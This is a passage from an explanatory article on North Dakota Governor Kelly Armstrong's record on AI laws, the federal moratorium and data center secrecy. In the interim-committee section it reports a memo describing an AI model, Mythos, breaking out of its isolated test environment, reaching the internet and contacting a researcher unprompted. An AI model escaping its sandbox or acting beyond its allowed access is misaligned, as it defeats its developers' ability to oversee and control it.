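The veto was consistent with Armstrong's position during the campaign. When the moderator of the April 2024 debate asked about banning books, Armstrong said he was torn, but he wanted school boards in Dickinson or Fargo to decide rather than the legislature. Miller answered that children move between districts and need the same protection everywhere. Armstrong accepted that argument for school sports, and he was willing to keep pornography out of school libraries, but he thought local boards should decide about particular books.

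Piepkorn had gone further, saying he would have vetoed the state's existing library restrictions. He said that in the first year of those restrictions, Bismarck's library had received one complaint, about a children's book, and had kept the book. Armstrong never took that position as a candidate, and his veto blocked new restrictions but left the existing ones in place.

He also vetoed a bill that would have created state-funded savings accounts for private school students. In October he had said he believed in school choice but not in vouchers, because private schools could raise their tuition to absorb the money. But he signed a bill that laid the groundwork for charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently. In March he had turned down a tax credit for prison industries, saying such an exception must bring the state a significant economic benefit.

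On 14 June 2025 the state Republican Party censured Armstrong for the library veto. An attempt to censure him while he was in Congress had narrowly failed. The censure was a formal rebuke that did not affect his powers as governor, but it showed how far he had moved away from many activists in the party he had once chaired.

In the 2026 legislative elections, Armstrong endorsed and gave money to candidates who had supported his property tax plan or who faced opponents from the party's populist wing. Critics on the right objected to his involvement, but 19 of the 20 candidates he backed won.

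## AI laws, state power and data centers, 2025–2026

In his first legislative session as governor, Armstrong also signed three laws on AI-generated images and voices, and a health insurance law that the press described as a check on AI. Legislators sponsored all four, and Armstrong's only known role was signing them. None drew more than three opposing votes in either chamber, so the legislature could easily have overridden a veto, and his signatures are weak evidence of his own views. Representative Josh Christy, a Republican, was more involved, sponsoring or cosponsoring all three laws on AI-generated content and a broader deepfake bill that failed.

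### Deepfakes and political advertising

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025), a bill on political advertising, requires political content to carry a prominent label if it uses AI "to visually or audibly impersonate a human". The label reads, in capitals, "This content generated by artificial intelligence." Representative Jonathan Warrey, a Republican from Casselton, was the bill's lead sponsor.

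The law requires the label on a fake recording of an opponent's voice, but not on a speech drafted by a chatbot or an AI picture of an empty factory. This is narrower than KVRR's report that the label would go on any political communication made wholly or partly with AI. A campaign may run the fake recording if it adds the label, though the state's separate law on false political advertising could apply. The office of the North Dakota Secretary of State (2025) asked legislators to support the bill so that voters could better tell when content might have been altered.

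North Dakota already punished people who spread sexual images of others without consent. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1351* (2025) extended those offenses to deepfakes by defining such an image as "real, altered, or computer-generated". Distributing one to humiliate the person it shows, or after that person has objected, is a class A misdemeanor, the most serious grade below a felony. Victims can also sue, and a court can award them their losses or up to $10,000 from each defendant, whichever is greater, plus any profit the defendant made. Websites are not liable for what their users post.

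Several of the offenses apply only if the victim had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the image. That test makes more sense for real photographs than for deepfakes, and a court would have to decide what it means for a scene that never happened. Victims can avoid this problem by giving notice that they object, because anyone who knowingly distributes the image after that commits an offense whether or not the privacy test is met.

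Christy was the lead sponsor of House Bill 1386, which extended the ban on possessing sexual images of children to images made with AI or other software. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1386* (2025) counts a computer-generated image as a minor if it appears to show someone under 18, so prosecutors do not need to prove that a real child was involved. Possession is a class C felony, or a more serious class B felony if the offense involves twenty or more images or a child under 12, among other grounds. The law could face a constitutional challenge because in 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that only appeared to show children.

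The legislature rejected a general ban on deepfakes. House Bill 1320 would have made it a crime to produce, possess or share an altered image, video or recording of a person without that person's consent, according to BillTrack50's *HB1320* (2025). Todd Ewell, from the state agency that provides lawyers for poor defendants, gave legislators the example of a fake video of Tom Cruise flying off a house into a pool. Under the bill, everyone who kept a copy would be committing a misdemeanor. The North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025) record a 10–0 recommendation against the bill, after a discussion of satire and intent to deceive. The full House voted it down 69–17 the next day, so no general law on fraudulent deepfakes reached Armstrong.

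### Insurers and prior authorization

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 2280* (2025) covers prior authorization, the approval an insurer may require before paying for a treatment. The bill does not mention AI or algorithms. It allows a licensed physician or pharmacist to deny a request, and the reviewer must have treated patients with the condition. Government Technology's *North Dakota Law Expected to Curb AI Influence in Health Care* reported instead that only a licensed physician, and not AI, could now deny a request.

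The law therefore restricts AI only indirectly. Software can still approve requests by itself, because only denials need a physician or pharmacist. It can also recommend a denial, and the law sets no minimum time for the reviewer to spend on the case before agreeing. The deadlines may matter more to patients. Insurers have seven days to decide ordinary requests and 72 hours to decide urgent ones, and any request not decided in time counts as approved.

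Senator Scott Meyer, a Republican from Grand Forks, was the lead sponsor of SB 2280, and the hospital group Essentia Health led a coalition of 20 organizations supporting it. Meyer cited figures from Medicare Advantage, the privately run health plans for older Americans, where more than 83 percent of the denials appealed in 2022 were overturned. Appealed denials may not be typical, since people are more likely to contest a weak one. Several insurers objected that the bill would raise costs. Armstrong signed it on 21 April 2025, according to Plural Policy's *SB 2280* (2025), and it took effect the following January.

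### The governors' letter on the AI moratorium

The new laws were about two months old when Congress came close to suspending many state AI laws. In May 2025 the House had passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, with a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. On 27 June Armstrong and 16 other Republican governors wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson, asking them to remove the moratorium.

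Armstrong signed the letter but probably did not write it. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the group, according to her office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*. A sentence in the letter about curbing "AI's worst excesses while also encouraging its growth" closely matches her X post from the day before.

The governors cited protections that states had already passed. Arkansas had banned sexually explicit AI images of real people, and Utah required disclosure when someone was dealing with an AI system. The governors didn't mention North Dakota, although two of the laws Armstrong had just signed resemble those in Arkansas. They wrote that under the moratorium, such protections would have to wait for federal rules that did not yet exist.

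The governors also argued from federalism. They called the states "laboratories of democracy", where one state can try out a rule and the others can learn from it. They complained that Congress was using a provision buried in a large bill, without proper public debate, to take away the states' right to regulate AI "in any way". This argument left room for federal law. The governors said Congress should also support protections like theirs, so their main complaint was that state rules would be removed before federal ones existed.

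They were careful not to oppose Trump or the AI industry. They praised the rest of the bill, endorsed the president's "vision of American AI dominance" and described AI as the next front in industrial competition with China. But they said the country should not sacrifice people's health and safety to win.

Supporters of the moratorium thought state regulation itself threatened that competition. Legislators across the country had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. A company that offers an AI model online usually offers it in every state, so it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or maintain several versions. Small companies would find this hardest, a concern Armstrong had raised about privacy law in 2020. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology trade group, argued that a pause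 would give Congress room to write clear national rules. But the moratorium, which would have lasted ten years, did not itself supply those rules.

The letter was less reliable on how the provision worked. By late June, the Senate's version had become a condition on money from a federal broadband program. The governors did not mention that a state could keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up the money. The Senate parliamentarian had also asked for wording clarifying that only $500 million in new funding was at stake, not the program's full $42.5 billion. Even so, a share of the $500 million could matter to a rural state.

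"In any way" was also an exaggeration. The Senate text exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and laws that placed no "substantive" requirements on AI models. North Dakota's laws on sexual images might well have survived, because they punish people for what they do with an image and place no requirements on the model that made it. The disclaimer law was probably at greater risk because it applies specifically to AI content.

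On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, and the bill became law without it. It is hard to say how much the governors' letter contributed, because 40 state attorneys general and 260 state legislators had already sent their own.

### The executive order of December 2025

The White House and Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pause state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, but failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against such laws. Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* explained that the order does not ban them. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and directed officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration disliked. The funding condition revived the financial pressure that the Senate had rejected in July, without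 a vote in Congress.

Earlier that week Trump had complained that companies could not be expected to get 50 approvals for everything they did, and at the signing he said "we must be unified". The order directed his advisers to draft a national framework for Congress to pass, without overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety or on state governments' own use of AI. North Dakota's law on AI-made images of children seems to fit the first exception, but its disclaimer law fits neither.

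In April 2026 the Justice Department also moved to join a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms. Colorado later replaced that law with a weaker one.

Armstrong's view of the order is unclear from the June letter, since he objected to a provision in a bill while endorsing Trump's wider AI policy. On 20 February 2026 he appeared on a C-SPAN program about bipartisanship with Matt Meyer, the Democratic governor of Delaware. The topics listed for Ceasefire's *North Dakota Governor Kelly Armstrong (R) & Delaware Governor Matt Meyer (D)* (2026) range from immigration to child care and do not include AI or data centers. Armstrong said on the program that he thought Washington overstepped in many ways, but not in enforcing immigration law, which he considered a federal matter. He also said that the Trump administration responded when governors got in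 touch, though not always with the answer they wanted.

### The interim committee

North Dakota's legislators began preparing for more AI laws in 2026. Senate Majority Leader David Hogue, Representative Mike Nathe and others announced an interim Artificial Intelligence and Data Center Committee that would include citizen members. In a statement from the Governor's Office, Armstrong said he was "excited" about the initiative and had offered the committee whatever support it needed from his administration.

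The North Dakota Legislature's AI study has to consider four subjects: federal and state AI laws, federal attempts to preempt state laws, economic opportunities, and "AI exceeding human control". The background memo for members, *Artificial Intelligence Study* (2026), gives several examples of AI exceeding human control. During an internal safety test, an AI model called Mythos broke out of the isolated environment where its developer, Anthropic, was running it. It reached the internet and, without being told to, contacted one of the company's researchers. The memo also describes work toward AI systems that design their own successors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 percent chance that AI systems would do this without human help by 2028.

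The same memo summarizes laws in California, New York and Illinois that require the largest AI developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. Illinois will also require a yearly audit by an outside firm. But the memo proposes a modest plan for North Dakota, under which members might hear from agencies and businesses, follow news from AI developers, look at the skills workers will need and discuss possible regulation. No item deals specifically with keeping AI under human control. Armstrong's statement referred only to the "opportunities and challenges" of AI and data centers.

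At the first meeting, on 15 July 2026, Warrey, the committee's chairman, called for a "North Dakota-first approach" that would let innovation thrive while protecting citizens "within reason". KFGO's *North Dakota lawmakers explore options for limited regulation of AI* (2026) reported that members wanted to know more about transparency, education and the safety of children. Todd Porter, a Republican representative from Mandan, thought many of the laws in other states were unenforceable. Barrie Tabin of the National Conference of State Legislatures told the committee that Congress was discussing several AI bills but none was moving quickly through both chambers, so the committee had to plan state rules without knowing whether a federal law would displace them.

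More than 70 people filled the room, and their comments were mostly about data centers, according to KFGO's *Data center concerns dominate public comment for new legislative committee* (2026).

### Data centers and secrecy

As a candidate in 2024, Armstrong was wary of multibillion-dollar projects that came with no plan for housing. As governor, he was warmer toward Applied Digital's data center in Ellendale. He toured the site and a local housing project, and signed a bill that made it easier for data centers to install backup generators. AM 1100 The Flag's *Armstrong signs backup power generator data center bill* quoted him as calling Ellendale "a shining example of the public and private sectors working hand-in-hand". His praise was partly for the new housing there, so he may have thought this project met his earlier condition.

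Applied Digital's next project, near Harwood, north of Fargo, became the main example for people who thought developers were too secretive. According to Senator Tim Mathern, a Democrat from Fargo, local residents learned about it only six weeks before the company planned to break ground. Mathern prepared two bills for a special session that Armstrong had called for September 2026. One would have paused construction of new AI data centers. The other, Senate Bill 2406, targeted nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) between public bodies and the developers of data centers and other industrial projects.

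Under SB 2406, a company that signed a nondisclosure agreement with an agency could not get a permit or zoning change from that agency. If the agreement came to light later, the company could lose a permit it already had. Mathern said officials were keeping even a project's existence and location from the public, and that breaking the state's open records laws had few consequences. David Tamisiea of the North Dakota Catholic Conference said the threat to permits gave the bill "teeth".

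Armstrong testified on 1 September, the day before the session opened. He supported an amendment by Warrey, a sponsor of the bill, to let agencies sign NDAs about information that state law already treats as confidential. Without it, he said, the state-owned Bank of North Dakota could promise confidentiality to a farm that wanted a loan but not to an ethanol plant, because the plant would count as an industrial project. He also said that consultants who advise the state on investments usually insist on confidentiality so that competitors cannot see their analysis. Erickson (2026), in *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*, reported that Armstrong considered the bill unnecessary even with the amendment, because he believed the public records laws already prevented officials from signing NDAs.

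That last claim is hard to reconcile with other testimony. Nick Phillips, an executive at Applied Digital, said his company had used NDAs in North Dakota, in compliance with state law. He said one lasted about six weeks while the company worked out whether the Harwood project was viable. He and Armstrong could both be right if the agreement was with a private party or covered information that was already confidential. In either case, the amended bill might not have prevented the agreement.

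Mathern wanted to strengthen enforcement of the records laws. Armstrong acknowledged that there was "debate about the enforcement side" but objected that the bill punished a company for an official's violation. This objection is most persuasive when a project is already under way. Terry Effertz of TechND, a technology industry group, warned that "a paperwork violation" could lead the state to undo a project that a town was counting on. But a company that signs an NDA is a party to it and benefits from the secrecy, so there is a reasonable case for refusing it a permit at the start. Austin Foss, a Democratic representative who supported the bill, called the current penalties "a slap on the wrist" and wanted both sides of such an agreement to be held responsible.

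The joint committee adopted Warrey's amendment on 2 September and then recommended that the Senate reject the bill. Warrey himself voted against it. Some members argued that a three-day session was too short for such a complex subject (KFGO, *N.D. data center nondisclosure bill lacks support in committee*, 2026). The Senate defeated the bill 32–15. Republican Senator Jerry Klein objected that the bill's terms were broad enough to cover a hospital's IT room or a school district's server room (Erickson, *Bill banning data center & industrial project NDAs falls*, 2026).

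Mathern had also tried to use the bill to end the sales tax exemption for data center equipment. He put the exemption's cost at $16 million a year, up from a few hundred thousand dollars (Bertsch, 2026, *Data center debate heats up ahead of special session*). The committee ruled that his amendment was not relevant to the bill and did not consider it.

Legislators are drafting bills for the regular session that begins in January 2027. Anna Novak, a Republican representative from Hazen, in the state's coal country, is working on one about data centers' electricity costs, their water use and what must happen when they close. She described it to colleagues in October, according to KFGO's *Data center legislation begins to take shape in North Dakota* (2026).

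KFGO's *Dem-NPL State Sen. Selzler of Fargo seeks limits on Flock-style cameras* (2026) reported in November that Jamie Selzler, a Democratic state senator from Fargo, plans a bill on automated license plate readers such as those sold by the company Flock. Armstrong had discussed opposition to these cameras in an August radio interview, covered in Erickson's *Armstrong discusses kratom, data centers, school meals & opposition to flock cameras* (2026), but that does not mean he shares it. The cameras record the plates of passing cars whether or not the police suspect the drivers of anything, which is similar to what he had earlier criticized about geofence warrants.
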